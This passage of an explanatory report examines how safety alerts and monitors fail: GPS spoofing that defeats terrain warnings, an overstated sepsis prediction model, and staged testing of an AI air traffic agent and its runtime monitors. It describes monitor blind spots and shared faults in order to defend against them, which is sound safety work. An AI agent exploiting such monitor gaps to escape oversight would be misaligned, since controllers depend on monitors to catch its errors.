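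A working alarm can also fail to reach anyone. In October 1996, a small aircraft crashed in Maryland after the system had generated four alerts that controllers did not recall seeing or hearing. An NTSB investigator later found heavy paper over the only alarm speaker in the radar room.

The tower at Guam did not receive audible alarms until October 1999. In late September, an FAA representative had told the NTSB that the tower was receiving them. The equipment could sound the alarm there, but only if the radar controller formally transferred responsibility for the aircraft's data on the display, and local procedure did not include that step. The FAA therefore needed to change how the two facilities used the alarm.

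After the crash, the FAA began to require flight checks and ground certification of the warning system whenever it commissioned a new radar, with periodic checks afterward. It also put software changes under central oversight. The checks test the installed system, including its local settings, so the FAA does not have to assume that every site works like the version engineers validated.

### When the position itself is false

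The NTSB also considered terrain awareness and warning systems, a newer type of alert that goes directly to the pilots. In a simulation of flight 801, such a system gave a first warning about 60 seconds before impact and an instruction to pull up about 45 seconds before. These systems detect terrain ahead by comparing the aircraft's position with a stored map. Their warnings don't have to pass through controllers, but the systems depend on having the aircraft's position.

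Many aircraft get that position from satellite navigation, such as GPS. Jamming drowns out the satellite signals, so the receiver loses its position. Spoofing replaces them with counterfeit signals that make the receiver calculate a false position. *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026), a bulletin from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), reports that both have increased since February 2022, especially near conflict zones.

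Suppose counterfeit signals shift an aircraft's calculated position from the sea to a mountain range and lower its calculated altitude. The terrain system may then issue a pull-up warning when nothing is in the way, even if its map and warning rules are correct. Counterfeit signals could also shift the calculated position away from a mountain that is ahead, which might prevent a warning.

The same error can spread to surveillance displays, because aircraft broadcast their satellite-derived position through a system called ADS-B, which controllers and other aircraft use to follow traffic. An aircraft receiving spoofed satellite signals may therefore appear in the same wrong place on a controller's screen and on its own navigation display, so agreement between the two does not show that the position is correct.

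In one respect, a spoofed position is more dangerous than the radar gaps and outdated flight plans that could mislead the air traffic control agent. It can keep arriving on time, so it would pass a check on the age of the data that would catch a position that had stopped updating. Comparing the broadcast position with radar could reveal the error, because radar measures the position separately.

A false terrain warning can also interfere with collision alerts. EASA notes that some crews have responded to false warnings by climbing rapidly without coordinating with controllers. It also notes that a pull-up warning takes priority over traffic alerts. At 4,000 feet per minute, an aircraft climbs 1,000 feet, a common vertical separation between airliners, in 15 seconds. TCAS may correctly detect the resulting conflict while the crew is still hearing "pull up".

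### A known fault without a complete correction

EASA's first bulletin, *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage Leading to Navigation Surveillance Degradation* (March 2022), listed terrain warnings among the effects of interference, along with inconsistent positions on navigation displays and the loss of ADS-B. An update from EASA (2024) added rapid climbs and said that spoofing was riskier than jamming because it is harder to detect and may affect several systems at once.

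EASA's July 2026 bulletin describes a further rise in the intensity, sophistication and severity of interference, based on data from its network of analysts and open sources. The bulletin does not count false terrain warnings, so it cannot be used to estimate what share of pull-up warnings in affected airspace were genuine.

EASA recommends several measures:

- Pilots should check their position against ground-based navigation aids, compare satellite time with other clocks, and report anything unusual to controllers.
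- Airlines should train crews to recognise interference and make sure that backup systems for flights into affected areas do not themselves rely on satellite signals.
- Air traffic control providers should make surveillance resilient to interference, watch more closely for aircraft leaving their cleared routes or altitudes, and regularly review whether their capacity and separation minimums are still appropriate.
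- Manufacturers should assess what happens when interference affects several systems at the same time.

Most of these checks depend on information that the interference does not affect. Crews can do them more easily before a warning than during one, since a crew that hears "pull up" may have only seconds to respond. Ignoring a real warning could be fatal, so pilots cannot safely treat every warning in an affected area as false.

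EASA does not currently consider the problem an unsafe condition that would justify mandatory action, and its recommendations are voluntary. It describes the 2026 bulletin as interim and may issue directives later. More than four years after the first bulletin, pilots still have no cockpit alert that distinguishes spoofing from jamming, and they may not notice spoofing right away.

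## A sepsis alert in hospitals

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. Early treatment saves lives, so many hospitals use software that checks patients' records and raises an alarm when sepsis looks likely. One of the most widely used tools is the Epic Sepsis Model, which the health-records company Epic Systems released in 2018 and revised in 2022. Independent researchers compared the original version's scores with patients' outcomes and found that the model performed much worse than Epic had reported.

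The model gives every patient a score from 0 to 100 and updates it about every 15 minutes from the electronic record. When the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen, an alert prompts clinicians to consider treating the patient for sepsis. They decide whether to order tests, start treatment or do nothing.

Epic developed the model on past patient records from three health care organisations, not in a simulator, so the case cannot show how much accuracy a monitor loses between simulated and real data. The records already had the missing and late entries of real patient data. They also included clinicians' actions, which a model can learn from. An air traffic monitor could learn from controllers' actions in the same way if it were trained on recorded flights, but not if it were trained in a simulator where the agent gives all the instructions.

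### The evaluation at Michigan

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) evaluated the original version at the University of Michigan's health system. The study covered 27,697 patients, who had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of these stays, or 7%.

The area under the curve (AUROC), here the chance that a patient with sepsis scores higher than one without it, was 0.63 at Michigan, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. With an alert threshold of 6, the results were:

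| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model detected 33% of sepsis cases and raised an alert in 18% of hospital stays. Only 12% of the alerts were correct, so clinicians would have had to check about eight patients to find one with sepsis. Many of the correctly flagged patients were already receiving antibiotics, which made those alerts less useful. The model identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, about one for every 38 alerts.

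At this threshold, the model was right in about 80% of stays, while software that never raised an alarm would have been right in 93%. Tech Brew (2021) misinterpreted the model's AUROC of 0.63 when it reported that the model was "only correct 63% of the time".

Part of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's comes from different definitions of sepsis. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when clinicians intervened. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of US health agencies. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but its definition was not the one that matters to patients or hospitals. The fall from 0.76–0.83 to 0.63 therefore reflects both a change of hospital and a change in how sepsis was defined.

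### Alerts at the start of COVID-19

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, examined how the alerts changed when the mix of patients changed suddenly. They compared alerts from two separate weeks at each health system, one three weeks before its first COVID-19 case and the other three weeks after.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
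| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 | −35% |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 | +43% |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% | |

Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. But the absence of healthier patients cannot explain the whole rise. Even if none of the absent patients would have triggered an alert, the share would have been only 14% (953 alerts among 6,634 patients). The rest of the rise must have come from new patients or from existing patients whose condition had changed.

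The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, after nurses said there were too many. Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure the alerts' accuracy, so the additional alerts may have been as accurate as the earlier ones. They point out that even correct alerts might not have helped, because many hospitals' response procedures were designed for bacterial sepsis, while COVID-19 is caused by a virus.

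### Alerts that follow the clinicians

A clinician who suspects sepsis may order a blood culture, a test for infection in the blood. The order enters the patient's record, where the model can use it. The original model also used antibiotics as an input. Its score could therefore rise because a clinician had already recognised the problem.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, and clinicians order blood cultures for 40 of them and for 20 patients without sepsis. Software that raised an alarm after every blood culture order would detect 80% of cases, with a precision of 67% and an AUROC of 0.89. It would look excellent in a test on past records, but the alarms would give clinicians no new information. If the test counted only alarms raised before the order, the software would detect no cases.

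In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) ran such a test on the original model. They measured its performance at the same threshold of 6 on 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. They took an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis. Lactate in the blood can rise when organs are short of oxygen.

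| Scores counted | AUROC | Detection rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before clinicians began to act | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before clinicians acted, the model did no better than chance. Its precision was 5%, about the same as choosing patients at random. The second row, which is close to the 2021 result, still counts many late alerts as correct, because in 85% of sepsis cases clinicians had begun to act before the patient met the criteria.

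The loss of clues from clinicians explains only part of the decline, because early predictions also have less data. The record of a typical patient with sepsis contained 22 orders at the first sign of treatment and 79 when the patient met the criteria. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no clinicians' orders. With earlier predictions, its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, and the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. The Epic model's larger fall is consistent with a reliance on clinicians' actions, but much of the decline may come from predicting earlier.

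The official time of onset can also make late alerts look early. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases. On average, they recommended starting antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition, which many developers use to train their models. An alert three hours before that point would count as early, but it would come four hours after the average time at which these clinicians recommended treatment.

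An explanation could help if it showed that the score had risen mainly because of a recent antibiotic order, since the clinician who placed the order would then know that the alert added little. But the alert would already have interrupted someone.

### Epic's reply

Epic objected in 2021 that the Michigan researchers had not done the analysis and tuning that should come before live use. Its spokesperson told TechTarget that the threshold flagged a broad group of patients and so produced more false positives, and that the model would probably have identified 183 patients "who otherwise might have been missed". The company also said customers could see the model's full formula.

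The objection about tuning is reasonable, since a model adjusted to Michigan's patients might have performed better. The objection about the threshold is weaker. Michigan used a threshold of 6 for its own alerts, within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic recommended. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed even more cases, and it would not have changed the AUROC. Customers with access to the formula could see that antibiotics were an input, but not how much of the measured accuracy came from predictions made after clinicians had acted.

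In 2024, Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had published evidence that the model benefits patients (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*). One such study, by Cull and colleagues, found that the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital were 44% lower after an alert based on the model was introduced. It compared patients before and after the change and used billing codes to identify sepsis. If staff became more aware of sepsis and began recording milder cases, the death rate would have fallen even if no additional patients survived.

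### The current version

The figures from Michigan and the COVID-19 study are for the original model. Epic released version 2 in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and each hospital system can retrain it on its own records. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, according to Epic, but more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions at four health systems. Of 227,091 patient visits, 7,401 involved sepsis. Each system had retrained version 2 on its own past patients. The researchers chose a threshold for each system that detected 60% of cases.

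| Health system | AUROC | AUROC before clinicians acted | Threshold | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 14 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 | 29 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 0.89 | 37 | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 35 | 4% | 20% |

These results broadly match the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic reported for version 2. The old version scored 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. Version 2 also lost little accuracy when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians acted. Its correct alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first relevant order.

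No single threshold would have suited all four systems. Precision also depended on how common sepsis was, as the precision formula predicts. MetroHealth had a much lower false-alarm rate than Oregon but also lower precision, because sepsis occurred in 1.8% of its analysed visits, compared with 6.4% of Oregon's.

Epic advises against using scores from the first hour of care if a blood count result is not yet available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that period from the 60% detection rate. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If they are counted as missed, the detection rate there falls to 42%.

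Other evaluations also found that version 2 ranks patients better. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports that Currey and Tarabichi (2025) measured an AUROC of 0.90 for version 2 in one emergency department, compared with 0.77 for the old version. Dutta and colleagues ran a locally trained version in a silent test, the hospital equivalent of a shadow trial, on 198,494 visits in the Mass General Brigham system.

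The model's AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three definitions of sepsis the researchers used. Counting only scores from before blood culture or antibiotic orders made little or no difference. But with the Sepsis-3 definition, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order. The new version's accuracy may therefore still depend partly on clinicians already suspecting sepsis, although predicting sepsis earlier is also harder.

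### Alerts that change the record

Once clinicians see the alerts, their reactions can make the model look more accurate. The version of Sepsis-3 that Wong, Currey and colleagues used counts a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. Suppose a patient's kidneys are failing for a reason other than infection. If an alert leads a cautious clinician to order a culture and start antibiotics, the patient meets the definition and the alert counts as correct, even though the patient would not have counted as a case without the alert.

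Collision alerts have the opposite problem, because a conflict that a controller averts can look like a false alarm. The definition can also leave out missed cases. If neither the model nor the clinicians notice an infection, the patient receives no antibiotics and isn't counted as a case.

Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that live alerts may have inflated their results. They found no significant change in sepsis rates after version 2 replaced version 1, which suggests that the switch had little effect. But this comparison cannot rule out an effect of alerts in general, because version 1 already raised them. The silent test at Mass General Brigham did not influence clinicians, and its AUROC of 0.89 for Sepsis-3 is within the range at the four live sites.

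Retraining a monitor on records from live use could strengthen this effect. Some of the orders in those records would be responses to earlier alerts, so the new model could learn to predict the old one's influence. An air traffic monitor retrained on live traffic would have the same problem if its alarms had prompted some of the controllers' clearances.

### Alarm fatigue

Better ranking has not solved false alarms. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that a precision of 60% might reasonably balance alarm fatigue against better decisions. In the Mass General Brigham test, version 2's precision never exceeded 50%. At a threshold that detected 82% of cases, 21% of visits would have triggered an alert, and only 11% of those alerts would have been correct.

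*Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* describes an earlier alert with simple rules that raised so many false alarms that clinicians disengaged from it. The team chose the threshold for the replacement partly to avoid this, and accepted a detection rate of 76%, just short of its 80% target. An alert with too few false alarms can also be a risk if staff come to rely on it and check less carefully themselves, as controllers did with a conflict aid.

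The number of false alerts also depends on how researchers count them. In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 silently on 31,951 hospital stays at Tufts Medicine, without local retraining. When they counted each stay once, the AUROC was 0.86 and there were six false alerts for every correct one. They then checked the scores hour by hour to see whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The average AUROC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every correct one.

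The hourly count is closer to what clinicians experience, because the software can raise an alarm for the same patient many times. However, 0.62 is not typical of version 2. Dutta and colleagues also assessed individual predictions over eight hours and found an AUROC of 0.84 with the retrained model. The Tufts method is stricter in one respect because it compares patients at the same point in their stay, so the model cannot score higher just by predicting more sepsis soon after arrival, when it is more common.

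Many hospitals limit repeated alarms by muting a patient's alerts for several hours after the first. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of muting, the average AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, close to chance. They suggest that early false alarms silence later, more useful ones. If a patient triggers a false alarm at 8 a.m. and develops sepsis at 5 p.m., an eight-hour mute blocks every warning until 4 p.m., which leaves clinicians at most an hour's notice.

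## Evidence needed before relying on a tool in live use

Researchers found the original sepsis model's weaknesses after hospitals had started using it. An air traffic control provider would want to find such weaknesses before controllers rely on an agent, its explanations or its monitors. People could reasonably give four answers about what evidence that requires.

### Four answers

One answer is that simulator tests are enough once engineers have proved that the simulator matches reality. Real hazards are too rare to test a monitor on, but a simulator can produce thousands with known outcomes. Aviation already relies on such evidence. Lincoln Laboratory, for example, tested collision alerts on millions of simulated encounters. Keane and colleagues come closest to this view, because they consider fidelity essential for trusting that lessons from the digital twin carry over to real airspace.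 But they do not claim to have proved the twin's fidelity yet, or that fidelity alone would make an agent safe.

It is hard to prove that a digital twin is faithful to live conditions. A twin can match average speeds and still omit the detail that makes a monitor fail, such as one aircraft flying 20 knots faster than forecast.

A second view is that only live evidence counts. Pilots misunderstood a collision advisory that simulated pilots always obeyed correctly, and the settings that silenced the terrain alarm at Guam were specific to Guam. More simulation of the same kind would not have revealed either problem. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* partly supports this view, because it presents the live trial as the source of the operational evidence needed for future rules. The objection is that people would have to rely on the tool before the evidence existed,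 and that live traffic contains few hazards to learn from.

Others might accept that testing will always leave a gap and rely on runtime monitoring to cover it. A monitor only has to recognise that conditions have moved outside the tested range, so that a controller can take over. It does not have to predict every way the agent could fail. The case study's suggested strategies include monitors that trigger closer human oversight or a return to manual control. The argument for relying on a monitor is circular if nobody has shown that the monitor works in live conditions, and it is stronger when the monitor uses data that the agent does not.

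Performance may matter more than explanations. Clearances keep aircraft apart, and an agent can faithfully explain a dangerous clearance. Controllers in the Spanish TAPAS trials cared more about whether solutions worked than about how the software had found them. The case study leaves open whether an agent that consistently performs well should count as safe if its developers cannot fully explain its recommendations.

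Good average performance can hide a rare, serious fault. If the reward function gives too little weight to an unusual but critical situation, the agent may handle that situation wrongly every time. According to the case study, explanation methods alone would also struggle to reveal this fault. Testing the agent directly on rare situations is the better way to find it.

The tools' reliability has several parts that need different evidence, so none of the four answers is sufficient. Measuring a detection rate requires many hazards, which have to come mostly from simulation or altered recordings. Measuring a false-alarm rate requires ordinary live traffic. Testing whether explanations improve decisions requires controllers who are making decisions. A provider therefore needs several tests, and can do the safest ones first.

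### What regulators ask for

According to the case study, the UK has no established route for approving this kind of agent in live airspace. The most relevant document is CAP2970, the Civil Aviation Authority's guidance on AI in aviation. It covers transparency, explainability and human oversight, but the case study describes it as emerging and incomplete. Explanations would also have to make sense in terms of CAP493, the existing manual for controllers.

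EASA has published more detailed guidance for the EU. It does not bind the UK, but Keane and colleagues expect the UK regulator's guidance to be similar and have used EASA's guidance to plan their own assurance case.

| Text | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EASA AI Concept Paper, Issue 2 | March 2024 | Guidance |
| EU AI Act | In force since August 2024 | Law, with obligations phased in |
| EASA Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 | November 2025 | Proposed detailed specifications |
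| EASA AI Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | June 2026 | Proposed guidance |
| CAP2970 (UK) | | Emerging guidance |

EASA's 2025 proposal would set out what trustworthy AI means in aviation, in line with the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to add this general framework to the rules for each area of aviation. EASA's list of recent work in September 2026 did not include a second proposal.

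That list comes from a paper in which EASA (2026) told Asian and Pacific aviation authorities about its approach. EASA asks for explanations with a level of detail that suits the safety and operational context. It also wants evidence that a system works within its declared operational domain, including in abnormal and extreme conditions. The data should be of good quality and represent that domain, and the operator should have a way to detect data drift and declining performance after deployment.

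EASA's guidance divides AI into levels, and according to the case study, its requirements for explanations increase with the level. Level 1 AI assists people, while Level 2 AI works with them and may act under their oversight. The case study places its trial on the boundary between the two. Keane and colleagues place Bluebird's agents between Levels 2 and 3 because they can choose and carry out actions. The same agent could therefore need more evidence when it acts than when it only advises.

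EASA's paper does not explicitly call for revalidating an explanation method or monitor when traffic changes or developers update a model. Its questions about drift concern the AI system in use, which may or may not include the explanation and monitoring tools.

The paper includes a principle for AI-based tools used by approved organisations. If someone fully and independently checks a tool's output, the tool may not need qualification, meaning formal evidence that it is fit for its purpose. If people rely on the output without such a check, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk.

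If regulators applied this principle to explanations and monitors, an engineer who confirmed each explanation by other tests might not need a qualified explanation tool. A controller who relies on a monitor usually has no independent way to check that it is right when it raises no alarm, so the monitor would need qualification. Regulators would still have to decide how often to repeat the qualification tests.

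### Replaying recorded traffic

The simplest test is to replay recorded radar tracks, flight plans and clearances as if they were arriving live. The digital twin already has a replay mode. Because nobody acts on the results, engineers can test several versions of a monitor on the same day of traffic. They can also include winter months that the twin's trajectory predictor was not trained on.

Replaying recorded data through a monitor can show whether it responds to ordinary variety, as the language-model shift detector did when given mixed prompts. The recordings should include the original errors and delays. Some mistakes in NATS's historical data were corrected with information that was not available at the time, so a monitor may do better on the cleaned data than on a live feed.

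Engineers can also repeat deletion tests on recorded traffic to see whether explanations are still more faithful than a random choice of inputs. Replay is less useful for testing the agent's recommendations, because the recorded aircraft will not follow them. For example, the agent may recommend a turn that would have caused a conflict two minutes later, but the recording shows only what happened after the controller's own clearance.

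### Hazards that controllers prevented

Recordings also contain few losses of separation, because controllers resolve most conflicts before they occur. If 200 pairs of aircraft would have come too close and controllers kept 199 of them apart, the recording contains one loss of separation.

If a monitor raises an alarm for that pair and for 150 of the others, all 151 alarms are correct and the monitor has missed 49 hazards. A simple comparison with the recording would instead count one correct alarm, 150 false alarms and no missed hazards.

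Engineers can estimate what would have happened without the controller's clearance by predicting each aircraft's path from just before it was issued. But if the monitor uses the same trajectory predictor, the estimate and the monitor will share its errors. When the predictor underestimates an aircraft's speed, for example, the monitor may miss a conflict and the test may record that there was none.

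Engineers at the FAA have used a different method to test software that predicts conflicts. They take recorded flights that were safely apart and shift some of them in time so that the flights come too close. For example, two aircraft might cross the same point at right angles, at the same altitude and both at 450 knots, but 12 minutes apart. If engineers delay the earlier flight by 11 minutes and 20 seconds, the gap shrinks to 40 seconds. The smallest distance between the aircraft is then

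$$d_{\min} = \frac{v\,\delta}{\sqrt{2}} = \frac{450}{3600} \times \frac{40}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 3.5 \text{ nautical miles}$$

where *v* is the speed in nautical miles per second and δ is the remaining time gap in seconds. This is below the 5-mile minimum, so the monitor should raise an alarm. Both aircraft keep their recorded speeds, turns and climbs, including behaviour that a simulator might not reproduce. Engineers also know the outcome exactly, because neither recorded flight reacts to the new conflict.

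The method has several limits:

- The delayed aircraft flew in the winds of its original time. A shift of a few minutes may matter little, but a shift of several hours could combine aircraft from different weather.
- The recordings still contain clearances that controllers gave because of other traffic. After the shift, an aircraft may turn for no visible reason.
- A radar fault that affected both aircraft at 10:00 will affect one of them at 10:00 and the other at 10:11. This removes some of the shared faults that are most dangerous in live use.
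- Engineers choose how many conflicts to create, so the test can measure the detection rate but not the precision in live use.
- The recorded aircraft cannot follow new clearances, so the method can test an alarm but not whether the agent would have resolved the conflict.

Encounter models can provide more variety, but their aircraft behave only as the model allows, so the two methods are useful checks on each other.

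### How many hazards are enough

Suppose a monitor detects every hazard in a test. Its true miss rate may still be above zero, because the test may have been too small to include a miss. If the true miss rate is *m*, the probability of no misses in *n* independent hazards is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

$$(1-m)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad m = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

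The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To show that a monitor misses no more than 1% of hazards, engineers therefore need about 300 hazards without a miss. For 0.1%, they need about 3,000. Each miss increases the number they need.

| Misses in the test | Upper limit on the miss rate with 300 hazards | Hazards needed to show a rate of 1% or less |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 299 |
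| 1 | 1.6% | 473 |
| 2 | 2.1% | 628 |

Engineers should choose the number of hazards before the test. If they keep adding cases until the result looks good enough, the calculation no longer gives 95% confidence.

The hazards must also be independent. One conflict that lasts for 50 radar updates counts as one hazard, not 50. Delaying the same pair of flights by 100 slightly different amounts creates 100 conflicts, but a monitor that misses one of them will probably miss many of the others.

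The limit applies only to hazards like those in the test. Suppose 280 of the 300 conflicts involve level flight and 20 involve a descending aircraft. If the monitor misses none, its overall miss rate is probably below 1%, but the upper limit for descents alone is 14%. A sector where most conflicts involve descents would need a test that includes more of them.

These numbers are a strong reason not to wait for live evidence alone. At one genuine hazard a month, collecting 300 would take 25 years. If the agent makes 200 recommendations a day and one in 1,000 is dangerous, collecting 300 dangerous recommendations would take about four years. During that time, controllers would have to catch every dangerous recommendation the monitor missed.

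### Introducing faults on purpose

Replayed traffic contains only the faults that occurred during recording, so engineers can add others, such as a frozen radar position or a missing flight plan update. An aircraft flying at 450 knots travels 3.75 nautical miles in 30 seconds, so a short freeze can make its reported position wrong by most of the minimum separation distance. The case study recommends testing degraded data together with dense traffic and unusual conflict geometries, since the agent may cope with one problem at a time but not with several at once.

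The test should give the agent and the monitor the same faulty data, to show whether one fault disables both. Lin and colleagues' driving simulations did not do this.

If engineers introduce 500 faults and the monitor raises an alarm for 450, its detection rate is 90%. But if 100 of the faults lead the agent to give dangerous advice, and the monitor misses 40 of those, it detects only 60% of these faults. Engineers should therefore report the detection rate for dangerous faults separately.

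If position data stops updating, an explanation based on it will describe traffic that is no longer there. Engineers can check whether the display shows the age of the data, and then test in a simulator whether controllers notice the problem. These tests show how tools respond to known faults, but not how they respond to a fault that nobody thought to introduce or a setting that someone later changes at one site.

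### Running in the shadow of live traffic

A shadow trial, in which nobody acts on the tools' output, can reveal delays, missing values and unfamiliar traffic that recordings did not show. It can also provide a realistic false-alarm rate, although engineers still have to separate false alarms from correct warnings of conflicts that controllers then prevented. The false alarm about star ratings appeared during a shadow run, when nobody was relying on the monitor.

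Testing an agent's advice in a shadow trial is harder, because live traffic soon diverges from the agent's plan. Suppose the agent recommends a 20-degree turn, but the controller keeps the aircraft on its present heading. After five minutes at 450 knots, the aircraft is 13 nautical miles from where the turn would have put it.

Engineers can deal with this in two ways. They can reset the agent's picture to the aircraft's real positions after each recommendation, which keeps the traffic live but means they never see what a series of recommendations would have led to. Or they can let the agent keep instructing digital copies of the aircraft, which shows the effects of its decisions, but only as simulated.

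In the planned Bluebird trial, real aircraft would continue to enter the sector, but the agent would direct digital copies of them, which would move according to the twin's predictions. If the twin assumes the wrong climb rate, the trial could make a dangerous sequence of clearances look safe. Running both versions would help engineers distinguish errors caused by live data from errors that develop over a longer plan.

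Controllers in a shadow trial still plan and scan for conflicts themselves, so a good result is weak evidence of what would happen if they began to wait for the agent.

### Giving advice to controllers

The supervised trial in the case study would test how controllers react to advice. A safety officer would monitor the trial, and software would record every recommendation and the controller's response.

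The trial should report controllers' responses to good and bad advice separately, because a controller who accepts 99% of all recommendations may be judging good advice correctly or may have stopped checking. To learn whether explanations help, researchers could show them only on randomly chosen shifts.

To test whether controllers notice bad advice, researchers could bring the same controllers back to a simulator every few months and include some bad recommendations. Nobody should run this test in live traffic. The repeated sessions would test people who had grown used to good advice, which earlier simulator studies of a few days could not do.

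A controller's decision to accept or reject a recommendation does not prove whether the recommendation was right. Other experienced controllers could judge a sample of accepted and rejected recommendations without knowing the original decisions. Their judgements would be imperfect, since even the instructors who marked the Bluebird exam did not fully agree, but would provide some of the feedback that cannot be obtained from the traffic itself.

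### Releasing a tool in stages

After a successful trial, the provider could extend the tool one sector at a time. Each site needs its own checks, because radars, routes and settings differ. A single alarm threshold might work poorly across air traffic sectors, as it would have across the hospitals that tested version 2 of the sepsis model.

The provider should decide in advance what results would justify each expansion. Otherwise, people may treat a quiet period as success even if it contained few difficult situations. For example, a trial from January to March could provide little evidence of how the tools would perform in summer thunderstorms, even if they performed well throughout the trial.

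### When to recalibrate, suspend or return to manual control

In the case study, a trial oversight board sets entry and exit criteria and decides whether to continue, change or stop the trial. The criteria are difficult to set because, according to the case study, no such trial has taken place before. The board could begin by matching each response to the kind of failure.

| What happens | Suggested response |
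|---|---|
| False alarms become more frequent, but detection is unchanged | Recalibrate, then repeat the detection tests |
| Engineers change the agent, a radar or the sector's routes | Retest the monitor and regenerate the explanations before use |
| Data are too old or disagree with an independent source | Withdraw advice about the affected aircraft |
| Explanations do no better than random ones in faithfulness tests | Withdraw the explanations, and the advice too unless controllers have worked safely without explanations in a trial |
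| The monitor fails or misses a dangerous recommendation | Suspend the agent's advice and investigate |

The limits should allow for chance. If a monitor normally averages 20 false alarms a week, and these occur independently, it will raise 32 or more in fewer than one week in 100, so 32 would be a reasonable threshold for investigating. A threshold of 24 would be too low, because random variation would produce 24 or more false alarms in about one week in five.

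Missed hazards call for a stricter rule. A single miss can justify suspending an advisory tool, because the cause may affect other aircraft and the provider can suspend the tool without closing the airspace. One miss does not show that the monitor's miss rate has risen, since a monitor with a true miss rate of 1% would miss at least one of ten hazards about 10% of the time.

Recalibration can also make a monitor less safe, because a change that reduces false alarms usually reduces detections too. As with the language-model probes, testing on harmless cases alone cannot show what the monitor still detects. An air traffic provider would therefore need to keep a set of test conflicts and rerun them after each change.

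If staff switch off a monitor because it raises too many false alarms, they should also withdraw any advice that depends on it. Setting a written expiry date for the change and naming someone to restore the monitor would make a temporary change less likely to last for years, as one did at Guam.

The case study raises the question of who should have the authority to halt a trial. The controller on duty should be able to stop using the advice at once, because there may be no time to consult a board. Once engineers have found the cause and repeated the relevant tests, the board could decide whether to resume.

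Returning to manual control is only safe if a controller can handle the traffic alone. If a provider allowed more aircraft into a sector because the agent was helping, there might be nobody who could safely take over. During a trial, the provider should keep traffic within the normal limit for manual work and have controllers regularly practise without the agent. EASA likewise warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough".

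### The FAA's traffic-planning tool

The FAA has recently released SMART, an AI tool, in stages. Unlike the Bluebird agent, SMART plans traffic flows and does not separate aircraft. It uses about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, to predict congestion and recommend routes and departure times. The FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes it as a planning layer and says controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

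A mistake by SMART would usually waste time or fuel. It could also send too much traffic into one sector, but controllers would still have a chance to manage that traffic. The FAA can therefore justify using SMART on less evidence than it would need for an agent that recommends clearances.

The FAA began using the tool for three airports around Washington on 21 September 2026. According to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*, the aim was to reduce delays, not to improve safety. FAA staff and the leaders of local control facilities were supposed to review every suggestion before anyone acted on it.

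The FAA had planned to validate SMART for 90 days, but extended it to all 22 en route control centres on 10 November, after 50 days. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford told a House hearing on 1 December that airlines and others had asked to test it on routes outside the capital region, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation*. He also said validation with airlines was still under way.

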